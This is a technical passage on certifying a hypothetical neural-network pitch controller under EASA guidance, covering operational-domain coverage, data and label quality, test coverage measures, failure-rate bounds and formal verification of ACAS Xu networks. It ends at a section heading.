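EASA suggests dividing the space of conditions into cells and counting the data points in each. With the bands above, the number of cells is

8 × 8 × 8 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 30,720

The bands are coarse, with each airspeed band covering 30 knots and each altitude band 5,000 feet. Halving the width of the airspeed, altitude, angle-of-attack and centre-of-gravity bands multiplies the number of cells by 16, to 491,520. Adding the four remaining inputs (stick position, pitch attitude, pitch rate and vertical acceleration) to the original grid, with eight bands each, gives about 126 million cells. Recording one example in each would take about 700 flight hours, even if the aeroplane never visited a cell twice.

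Many cells describe conditions that should not occur. If the crew may extend the flaps only below 20,000 feet and 230 knots, 13,440 of the 30,720 cells remain. *From high dimensional spaces to verifiable ODD coverage* (2026) combines this kind of filtering with reducing the number of dimensions according to how critical they are. It notes that there is no standard engineering method for turning an ODD into evidence of coverage.

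Both ways of reducing the count need care. A crew can exceed the flap limit speed by mistake, so the aeroplane may still reach a cell that the operating rules forbid. The engineers should delete a cell only if the aeroplane cannot reach it or another part of the system handles it. They might also merge the eight altitude bands into two, on the grounds that altitude has little effect on the aeroplane's response at a given airspeed. That would leave 3,360 cells, but altitude is also an input to the network, and training may have made the network's commands depend on it in ways that the physics does not justify.

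The data also fill the cells very unevenly. Suppose the team records 1,000 flight hours, or 180 million examples. On average, each of the 13,440 cells would hold more than 13,000 of them. Now suppose that the aeroplane spends 1% of its time in moderate icing, 2% in the furthest-aft centre-of-gravity band and 0.1% above 10 degrees angle of attack. If these conditions were independent, the expected number of examples with all three would be

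180,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 36

At 50 examples a second, these 36 examples amount to 0.72 seconds of flight, perhaps a single gust. They have to represent every airspeed, altitude and flap setting in which the three conditions can coincide.

A complete grid can still omit an important parameter. The table above leaves out the aeroplane's weight, engine thrust and turbulence. Werner and colleagues assume that parameters missing from a specification have no effect, but require engineers to validate this. The assumption would fail for weight, because a heavier aeroplane needs a larger angle of attack at the same speed. Adding four weight bands would raise the original count to 122,880.

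The DLR team tested its method on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress the very large precalculated tables of ACAS X. The team started from a description of how people would use the system, then defined the OD, assigned functions to components and derived the ODD. They sorted the ODD's parameters into physical ranges and influences on the distribution of the data, and acknowledged that this sorting partly depends on the developers' judgement. This ODD was more detailed than others for the same use. More detail makes gaps easier to find but does not prove that none remain, so the method relies on expert review to judge whether any do, as EASA's objective DA-07 does.

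Collision avoidance is also an easier case than pitch control, because developers can generate examples for an empty cell from the original tables. The pitch team would need a flight test or a simulator it trusts. MLEAP, EASA's research project on approving machine learning, concluded that data completeness must be assessed case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert work.

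### Data quality, collection and labels

Under Objective DA-04, the applicant defines data quality requirements before collection begins. EASA builds on ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data, and asks the applicant to specify properties such as accuracy, resolution, origin, protection against corruption and relevance to the period of use. For the pitch controller, the requirements might include angle-of-attack readings accurate to 0.25 degrees and a timing difference between sensors of no more than 5 milliseconds. If the angle of attack is rising at 10 degrees a second and is recorded a tenth of a second late, every example in that manoeuvre is wrong by 1 degree, even if the sensor itself is accurate.

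Routine data cleaning can remove the examples that matter most. Suppose the recorded angles of attack average 4 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and a script discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. It would delete every reading above 10 degrees, where the controller has to start reducing nose-up commands. EASA allows developers to keep, cap or remove such outliers, depending on the effect on the data quality requirements.

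An inlier is a wrong value that looks normal, such as a steady reading from a frozen angle-of-attack vane. A range check won't find it, so the team has to compare the vane's reading with other measurements. EASA also asks developers to look for edge cases, corner cases and combinations that cannot occur. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses categories of data like these to work out how the surrounding system is affected and what mitigations are required. The draft ARP6983 is based partly on this approach.

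The applicant must document any scaling of the data and pass it on as a requirement for the flight software (DA-05). A common method maps each input to the range from 0 to 1:

x′ = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

An airspeed of 230 knots becomes (230 − 110) / (350 − 110) = 0.5. If a programmer enters 360 knots as the maximum instead of 350, the flight computer sends 0.48, and the network treats the speed as about 225 knots. Ordinary tracing and testing under DO-178C should catch this coding mistake.

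Labels are harder to produce. Supervised learning needs a correct answer for every example, and objective DM-02-SL requires the labelled data to meet the quality requirements. A person can't work out the right elevator command from eight sensor readings the way they can mark a runway in an image. Since the pitch team has no flight-ready algorithm to copy, it could build a reference controller on the ground. This slow program would try many sequences of elevator movements for each simulated manoeuvre and keep the one that best meets the closed-loop requirements.

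The reference controller can use information that the network lacks. Suppose it commands 2 degrees when the centre of gravity is forward and 1 degree when it is aft, while the network's eight inputs are the same in both cases. If the cases are equally common and training minimises the squared error, the network learns to command 1.5 degrees, which is wrong for both. More data would not help, so the team has to add the centre of gravity as an input, show that the error is harmless, or restrict the ODD.

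### Three separate data sets

Under Objective DM-06, developers divide the data into three sets. The training program adjusts the network's parameters on the training set, developers compare versions of the network on the validation set, and they leave the test set unused until they verify the chosen network. EASA expects strict independence between the sets at higher levels and may allow some shared data at lower levels.

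If the pitch team split its 180 million examples at random, almost every test example would have a neighbour in the training set from a fiftieth of a second earlier. The network could then score well on the test set by memorising the training data. The team should assign each flight whole to a single set, and preferably keep some aeroplanes and weather systems out of training.

The sets must be representative and complete. A representative set contains conditions in the proportions expected in service, so if moderate icing is expected 1% of the time, only 1% of the examples would involve it. To fill the icing cells, the team may raise that share to 20%, which makes the set more complete but less representative. The team can correct the average error by weighting each icing example by 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05 and every other example by 0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24. The applicant should also report the error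 in icing separately, because icing examples carry only 1% of the total weight in the average.

### Training and the first verification

Before training, the team decides how to measure performance, which networks to consider, how to choose among them, and what hardware and software to use. To meet LM-01, the team also describes the network's architecture. During training, developers repeatedly adjust the network and check it on the validation set.

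The test set must stay outside this loop. Cima and colleagues found the 2020 report misleading on this point and clarified it. They allow developers to evaluate several networks on the test set, but only under careful control. Suppose 20 versions of the pitch controller are all slightly too inaccurate, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An applicant should therefore log every use of the test set, and an authority should ask to see the log.

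When the engineers verify the trained network, they measure its performance, estimate how well it should generalise, and study the cases in which it fails. They pass these failures to the safety assessment, which might lead to more data, a different network or a smaller ODD. EASA expects such iterations, so the applicant has to keep data sets, requirements and network versions consistent with each other throughout.

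### Onto the flight computer

Developers usually train a network on a different computer from the one that will fly, and the conversion can alter its behaviour. To save memory, they might store each weight in one byte instead of four. A byte has 256 possible values, so over a range from −1 to 1, rounding changes a weight by up to about 0.004. A unit in the second hidden layer adds up 64 products. If the incoming signals are no larger than 1, its sum could change by

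64 × 0.004 ≈ 0.25

Rounding errors will usually partly cancel, but the team has to check that they do. The pitch controller has only 19 kilobytes of parameters, so the team has little reason to risk rounding them. Even with unchanged weights, the flight computer may add numbers in a different order and get different last digits. This should matter much less, because small changes in a ReLU network's sums cause only small changes in its output unless the weights are very large.

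Cima and colleagues therefore call for two kinds of verification on the flight computer. The first covers ordinary software properties, including execution time and memory use. The second covers accuracy. An applicant that relies on results from the development computer must show how the conversion affects them. The pitch team could replay its test flights through both versions and investigate any command that differs by more than, say, 0.01 degrees.

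### Returning derived requirements to the safety engineers

Decisions about the ODD, the data, the network and its implementation can create derived requirements. Under EASA's objective DA-08, the applicant must show that it has passed all of them to the system engineers and the safety assessment. Under DA-09, it must validate them and determine their effects.

Suppose the pitch controller performs badly in severe icing and the team excludes this condition from the operational design domain. The machine-learning team may see this as a change to one row of a table, but it means that the backup must take over whenever the aeroplane meets severe icing. If that happens once in 10,000 flight hours, the aeroplane loses the learned function at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the limit for a major failure condition. The safety engineers could reject the exclusion, or try to show that a planned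 handover has only minor effects.

DA-08 and DA-09 come close to DO-178C's objective on derived requirements, which Dmitriev and colleagues could not match to anything in the 2023 guidance. But DA-08 and DA-09 cover only written requirements, and nobody can identify the unwritten ones from the model's weights.

### Whether the ODD can replace a trace link

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper, reports that EASA calls the OD and ODD together a "proxy" for traceability. On this account, the applicant no longer shows which rule produced an output, but that the output occurred within the conditions it declared the system could handle.

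A paper that EASA prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 supports the general idea but does not use the word "proxy". EASA (2026) writes that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned system, and asks for evidence that the system works safely "within its declared operational domain". This is a weaker claim than saying that the domain replaces the missing links, so an applicant should agree the meaning of "proxy" with the agency before relying on the word in its case.

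The ODD serves one of a trace link's two purposes well, which is to show that nothing is missing. Its cells can serve as the parts in Aravantinos and Diehl's domain coverage model, so an empty cell reveals a gap. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes a formal method for linking data sets and ODDs in both directions for cars, but the links don't extend beyond the data set.

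The other task is to show that nothing unintended is present, and the ODD helps with this only when the unintended behavior occurs outside its limits. If a hidden unit becomes active above 13 degrees, which is outside the declared range, a monitor can hand over to the backup before the unit affects the elevator. If the unit becomes active at 8 degrees with the flaps extended, it distorts outputs only under conditions within the declared limits, so the ODD does not help to find it.

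### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the more natural method for a controller. The pitch team could reward a simulated aeroplane for following the stick smoothly and penalise it for exceeding 12 degrees angle of attack. This scoring matches the closed-loop requirements directly, and the team doesn't have to supply a correct command for every instant.

Reinforcement learning fits the W-shaped process badly because there is no fixed data set to check before training. The controller's commands determine which states it visits, so the data change whenever its parameters change. There are no labels for DM-02-SL to cover, and the division into three sets in DM-06 is much less meaningful. The simulator and the reward take the place of a fixed data set, and both can contain mistakes. If the simulator overstates the elevator's effect above 10 degrees, training may favour manoeuvres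 that work only because of that error.

Supervised learning from a reference controller avoids some of these problems, because the team can freeze the examples and inspect them before training. However, a reference controller developed in the same simulator can still exploit the same flaw. A small error by the network can also take the aeroplane into a state that the reference controller never reached and the examples do not cover, where the network may make a larger error. To cover such states, the team can fly the trained network in the simulator, label each state it reaches with the reference controller's command, add these examples to the training set and train again. The data then depend partly on the network, as in reinforcement learning, but the team can still check the final labelled set.

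Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper leaves reinforcement learning out of scope. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 in June, which it said covers reinforcement learning, and invited comments until 12 August. According to mefby, learning assurance in Issue 3 concerns whether the training data, scenarios or knowledge are correct, complete and representative. For a controller that learns in a simulator, the scenarios presumably take the place of the data set, so the team would have to show that its simulated flights cover the ODD. The team would also have to justify the reward, since a complete set of scenarios with the wrong reward still produces the wrong controller.

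*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety arguments to reinforcement learning, but demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. An applicant who wants the benefits of reinforcement learning now could use it on the ground to develop the reference controller, then train the flight network on that controller's commands. The flight network would then fall under supervised learning, but the authority would have good reason to ask how the applicant knows the labels are right.

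## Testing, coverage and failure rates

Careful control of the data and training gives the applicant reason to expect a good network, but engineers still have to test it. Under DO-178C, they write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercise. If they have tested every requirement and a line of code still hasn't run, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line is unintended. Structural coverage is therefore largely a way to find unintended code, which tracing can't do in the learned controller.

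### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

Suppose the conventional pitch control law contains this line, with the angle of attack (`alpha`) and the elevator command (`cmd`) in degrees:

`if (alpha > 10 && cmd > 0) cmd = reduce(cmd, alpha);`

The expression in brackets is a decision, and the two comparisons in it are conditions. DO-178C uses three coverage measures, and the strictest is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

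| Measure | What the tests must do | Enough for this line (alpha, cmd) | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | (11, 6) | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | (11, 6) and (8, 6) | A, B |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | (11, 6), (8, 6) and (11, −3) | A |

The first two tests differ only in the angle of attack, and the first and third differ only in the command. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, which is far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible combinations when n is large. Level D requires none of the three measures.

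Suppose a programmer forgot to remove a line used during flight tests, `if (test_mode) cmd = cmd / 2;`. No requirement mentions a test mode, so no requirements-based test turns it on. The coverage tool reports that `cmd = cmd / 2` never ran, and a reviewer asks why it is there. Even full coverage does not prove that a program is correct. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says it is arguable whether statement coverage ensures correct function, but accepts that high coverage increases confidence in the test results.

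### One test can cover the whole network

The flight program could compute the first hidden layer of the learned controller like this:

```
for (i = 0; i < 64; i++) {
    sum = b1[i];
    for (j = 0; j < 8; j++) sum += W1[i][j] * x[j];
    h1[i] = (sum > 0) ? sum : 0;
}
```

The second layer uses the same loops with different tables. One test in level cruise runs every statement. The decision in the last line of the loop, `sum > 0`, is true for active units and false for the others. Any ordinary input activates some of the 64 units and leaves others inactive, so the same test produces both outcomes. Each decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires no further tests. A single test can therefore reach the coverage required for level A, as Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out.

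The coverage result is useful because it shows that the inference program contains no forgotten test mode. But the coverage tool treats the 4,801 parameters as data, so the result would almost certainly be the same if they were random numbers. The unintended behaviour that the applicant needs to find is in those parameters.

In the hypothetical system, the learned controller is at level C and needs only statement coverage. The monitor, switch and backup are at level A and need MC/DC, which works for them as it does for any conventional software.

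The programmer could also write a separate `if` statement for each hidden unit. The program would compute the same commands, but decision coverage would now require tests that turn each of the 128 units on and off at least once. The amount of testing required therefore depends on coding style. Most proposed substitutes avoid this by counting the network's units instead of lines of code.

### Coverage measures for networks

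The first of these substitutes, neuron coverage, appeared in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) defines it and several successors. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed versions of MC/DC for networks, including sign-sign coverage, and proved that neuron coverage is a weaker requirement. The last column of the table below applies the definitions to the pitch controller.

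| Measure | What counts as covered | Items to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A unit's output exceeds a threshold, often zero, in at least one test | 128 |
| k-multisection coverage | A unit's output falls in one of k equal sections of its range in training | 128,000 if k = 1,000 |
| Boundary coverage | A unit's output goes above, or below, its range in training | 256 |
| Sign-sign coverage | Between two tests, one unit switches on or off, no other unit in its layer does, and a chosen unit in the next layer also switches | 4,096 |

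Half of the boundary items may be impossible to cover, because a ReLU unit that was inactive for some training example has already output zero, and no test can make it output less.

*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes structural measures like these from a smaller non-structural group. The main non-structural measure, surprise coverage, compares the network's internal response to each test with its responses to the training data, then measures how wide a range of these differences the tests cover.

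High neuron coverage is easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100% coverage, and notes that tests can still find new corner cases after coverage is complete.

Other measures are harder to satisfy, but nobody has established what score would be good enough. Usman and colleagues ran the 7,386 standard test images for TinyTaxiNet, a small network that estimates an aeroplane's position relative to the runway centreline. The images achieved 68% neuron coverage, 44% k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections, 28% sign-sign coverage and 2% boundary coverage. An authority could not tell from these figures whether the testing was adequate. The low boundary coverage may even be desirable, since it means the test images rarely pushed a unit's output outside the range seen in training.

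### Whether the measures find faults

Early studies reported that coverage rose when testers added adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) noticed that these studies had also made the test sets larger. They started with 5,000 ordinary images, which gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

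They therefore compared test sets of equal size. For nine pairings of a network with a data set, they built 500 test sets at each size (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs), mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. In general, none of the five structural measures had even a moderate positive correlation with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. One version of surprise coverage had a moderate to very strong correlation in more than half of the pairings, but its results were unstable and depended on settings that testers have little guidance for choosing. They left the MC/DC-like measures out of the main study because those measures take too long to compute.

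Counting wrong answers can also overstate how many faults a test set finds, because a hundred errors may have a single cause. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault. Using four image data sets and five networks, they found no correlation between coverage and faults in natural test sets. A measure of input diversity correlated with faults much better, and it required no information from inside the network.

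That measure does not transfer directly to the pitch controller. The measure treats each test input as a list of features and computes the volume that the lists span, which is zero whenever there are more tests than features. The pitch controller has eight inputs, so any set of nine or more tests would score zero unless engineers derived many more features from those inputs, for instance by describing whole manoeuvres.

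Some evidence supports structural coverage. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that tests covering more "critical pathways" through a network failed more often, with a significant correlation in every network studied. But the method links unit activity to test failures, so it seems better suited to locating the source of known failures than to deciding when testing is complete. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports, in agreement with Chen and colleagues, that surprise coverage correlates with error detection, while measures based on individual units' outputs do not.

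The most recent dispute concerns Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how much the outputs of a layer's units vary, individually and together. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduced NLC and reported that it correlates with a test set's ability to reveal faults. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that it isn't a proper coverage measure, because adding tests can lower the score. For example, if two tests give a unit the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's inventors avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in the critics' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

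Kim and colleagues also question whether coverage should be judged by fault detection. A single test that exposes a fault covers very little, while a thorough set of routine tests may cover a lot and expose nothing. Their point is fair and suits certification, where the purpose of coverage is to find unintended behaviour. Neuron coverage can occasionally help with this, because it shows which units stay inactive in every test, and engineers can then prune them. But it cannot identify a unit that is useful in some conditions and harmful in others, because that unit counts as covered. A reviewer also cannot work out what an uncovered unit was for by reading it, as they could with the forgotten test mode.

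An applicant can reasonably use neuron coverage to look for idle units, but should not offer it as a replacement for MC/DC. Coverage of the requirements and the ODD is better evidence. In its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA asks for requirements-based tests of the trained network and an analysis confirming that they cover every requirement (LM-10). It also asks for tests of the network's stability throughout the ODD (LM-12) and of its robustness to unusual, out-of-domain and adversarial inputs (LM-13). The evidence listed by Agogino and colleagues also includes coverage of the requirements by the input space and the data.

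### Counting hours without a failure

The applicant could also ignore the network's structure, run the controller for a long time and count dangerous failures. If these occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The table shows how many failure-free hours each target requires. The last column assumes a thousand simulators, each running at 100 times real time.

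| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Hours without a failure | One aeroplane flying non-stop | A thousand fast simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 2 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3.4 years |

Rushby's figure of 114,000 years corresponds to one billion hours, which would support the 10⁻⁹ target with only 63% confidence.

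A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The engineers would also want to fix the cause, and retraining can change all 4,801 parameters, so the earlier hours would have tested a different controller. EASA warns that further training iterations may make even the test data unusable, so that the applicant has to collect a new independent set.

Two papers from 1993 made the general case against this kind of demonstration. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot establish such low failure rates in any practical time. They added that running several versions of a program does not solve the problem, because nobody can demonstrate that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that someone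 with no prior opinion who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of doing so for another 1,000.

These limits matter less for the learned controller at level C. The invented safety case assumed one dangerous run of wrong commands in 10,000 hours, a rate that would take 30,000 hours to demonstrate. Ten aeroplanes flying 3,000 hours a year each could do this in one year. The network could compute commands during ordinary flights while a conventional control law moved the elevator. But the aeroplane would then reach only the states the conventional law takes it to, and the learned controller might take it to others.

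Simulators avoid that problem, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose it models one kind of icing wrongly, and aeroplanes spend one flight hour in a million in that icing. The controller might fail in every such hour, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, and three billion simulated hours would not reveal it.

Durand and colleagues reduce the number of simulated runs by using an algorithm to choose them. The algorithm tests the runway detector in a few conditions, fits a statistical model of where the detector fails, and uses the model to choose the next conditions. They stopped early, after 33 rounds, to illustrate a component that misses its target. The estimated failure rate was 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, 58 times the permitted 10⁻⁴. One of their remedies is to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway.

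The efficiency comes from assuming a statistical model, which can miss a small, isolated region of failures. A hundred random approaches without a failure would give an upper bound of only 3% on the failure rate, so most of the precision must come from the model. Durand and colleagues recommend flying some of the chosen conditions to check both the model and the simulator.

### Generalisation bounds

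EASA's objective LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA gives this example:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible this type of network is. It is the largest number of examples that such networks could classify correctly however they were labelled. The bound loosens as d increases, so a more flexible type of network needs more training examples for an equally tight bound.

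For the pitch controller, a command counts as wrong if it is more than 2 degrees off. The calculation uses a δ of 5% and assumes that d equals the number of parameters, 4,801, which is probably optimistic. With the 180 million examples from 1,000 flight hours, the bound is 0.017, which permits about 3,100 additional wrong commands an hour. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 600 million examples. Reducing it to one in 10,000 would take about 10¹³ examples and still permit 18 additional wrong commands an hour. Even these figures are too favourable, because successive examples are a fiftieth of a second apart and far from independent.

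EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. As an alternative, it suggests bounds calculated from a separate test set, which do not depend on the network's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of this kind, needs only about 15,000 independent test examples for a gap of 0.01. Under objective LM-14, the applicant must also use the test set to check any bound it claimed earlier.

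The MLEAP project, which EASA managed and the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme funded, tried several bounds on aviation problems. EASA names Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis as the consortium. They studied networks that transcribe air traffic control speech, find damage on aircraft, and reproduce the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) final report* (2024) found that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. It also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a better score can accompany worse performance on new data.

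The pitch controller is small enough to benefit from the favourable result. But the consortium concluded that a precise bound adds confidence that behaviour on the test data will persist, which is a much weaker claim than a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The report recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation of different scenarios and error analysis.

### When service differs from the tests

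The report also notes that generalisation bounds rest on assumptions about data quality. The most important of these, which the 3/n calculation shares, is that the test conditions occur in the same proportions as in service. Suppose the pitch controller makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 hours of moderate icing and never otherwise. If icing takes up 0.1% of the test hours, the measured rate will approach

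0.001 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

An airline on a northern route might spend 5% of its time in icing, and would experience

0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

The failure rate is 50 times higher, even though the network is the same and the calculation is correct. More testing with the original mix of conditions would only make the wrong figure more precise. The applicant should therefore demonstrate a separate rate for each important condition. But the 3/n bound then applies to the hours spent in each condition, and the rarest conditions take longest to test.

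### Why conventional software gets by without the numbers

Conventional level A software could not pass these tests either, because nobody runs a flight control program for three billion hours before certification. It would therefore be unfair to reject a network only because its developers cannot run it that long.

The conventional program has other evidence to support it. Most importantly, there is a reason to generalise from one test to many. If the earlier line of code works at 11 degrees, a reviewer can see that the same formula handles 10.5 and 11.5. Testers of ordinary software rely on this when they assume that inputs exercising the same code will all fail or all succeed. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for neural networks, because their logic is not explicit in the code and adversarial inputs violate it. The conventional program also has requirements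 that trace to code people have read, and its methods have been in use for decades.

The learned controller's inference program can meet every conventional objective, and learning assurance provides reviewed data and a documented process. However, the controller has no service record comparable to that of conventional software, and reviewers cannot read its parameters as they read code.

A neural network's partial equivalent to lines of code that handle a range of inputs is a region of the input space where the same hidden units stay active. Within that region, the network is a single linear formula, and a few tests can establish how it behaves. But a first layer of 64 units with eight inputs can divide the input space into as many as 5.1 billion regions, and the second layer divides these further. Engineers cannot test or review the regions one by one, so the closest substitute for reading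 the code would be a mathematical proof that covers all of them.

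## Proving properties of the network and the closed loop

A test shows what the learned controller does at one input, while a proof can cover every input in a region, such as all flight conditions with an angle of attack between 11 and 13 degrees. Engineers look for such proofs with neural-network verifiers, programs that take a network, a region of inputs and a property the output should have. The verifier proves the property for that region, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

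### Bounding a two-unit network by hand

Take an invented network with one input, the angle of attack α in degrees, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(α − 10)
h₂ = ReLU(α − 12)
u = 4 − 2h₁ + 2h₂

The network reproduces the angle-of-attack protection of the conventional control law for a pilot who asks for 4 degrees of nose-up elevator. The elevator command u stays at 4 degrees until the angle of attack α reaches 10 degrees, then falls to zero at 12 degrees and remains there. Suppose the engineers want to prove that u never exceeds 2 degrees while α is between 11 and 13 degrees.

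The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network.

1. α − 10 lies between 1 and 3, so h₁ lies between 1 and 3.
2. α − 12 lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The largest possible u combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 4 − 2 + 2 = 4. The smallest is 4 − 6 + 0 = −2.

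The result is correct but too loose to prove the property. The true range is 0 to 2, but the calculation combines h₁ = 1, which occurs only at 11 degrees, with h₂ = 1, which occurs only at 13.

Case splitting removes the excess. Only the second unit can be either on or off in this region, so the verifier treats the two possibilities separately. With the unit off, α is at most 12, h₁ lies between 1 and 2, and u lies between 0 and 2. With the unit on, u = 4 − 2(α − 10) + 2(α − 12) = 0. In both cases u is at most 2, which completes the proof.

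The leading verifiers also get tighter bounds than plain intervals give, by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs. Between 11 and 13 degrees, h₂ never rises above the line (α − 11)/2. Substituting this line into the formula for u gives u ≤ 13 − α, which is at most 2, so this method needs no split.

### How many cases there are

Each of the learned controller's 128 hidden units can be on or off, so there are up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, activation patterns. A computer checking a billion patterns a second would need about 10²² years to check them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network probably does not exist.

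Most of these patterns never occur. In the two-unit example, the second unit is on only above 12 degrees, where the first is also on, so one of the four patterns is impossible. Bounds also fix the state of many units, so those units need no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined all the others. For the pitch controller, 10% would be 13 units, which gives at most 2¹³ = 8,192 cases.

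The time a proof takes depends heavily on the size of the input region. At one test point, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove that a network's advice stayed the same when its inputs varied by up to 0.01, and about four hours when they varied by up to 0.1. A proof for the whole ODD must cover much larger regions, which an applicant would normally divide into smaller boxes. The number of boxes rises quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into eight gives 32,768 boxes for five inputs and 16.8 million for the pitch controller's eight.

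### ACAS Xu

Researchers have tested verifiers most thoroughly on the networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics. An array of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

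Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties and checked them with their verifier, Reluplex.

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁: if the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
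| φ₂: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| φ₃: if the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| φ₇: with a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| φ₈: with a large vertical separation and previous advice "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

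The counterexample to φ₈ confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of φ₂ occurred because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The team decided that this was acceptable even when the other aircraft was far away, so the mistake was in the property.

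The tools have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 186 combinations of a property and an ACAS Xu network, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47, including one to φ₇. Reluplex had taken more than four days in total to prove φ₁ for 41 networks, while PyRAT proved it for all 45 in under three seconds each, though on newer hardware.

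The pitch controller is small enough for formal verifiers, with 4,801 parameters compared with roughly 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. Durand and colleagues rejected these tools for their runway detector in 2023 because they were slow and restricted to small ReLU networks. That objection is now weaker because, in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although each property concerned only small changes to a single image.

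An applicant can also use a network that is only partly proved. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes a hybrid design that uses the networks wherever a verifier can prove that they agree with the original tables, and keeps the tables for the remaining regions. The design saves memory as long as those regions are small. The pitch controller has no table, but its backup controller could take over in the same way wherever a proof fails. Like monitor trips, these handovers would have to be very rare.

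### Following the aeroplane through time

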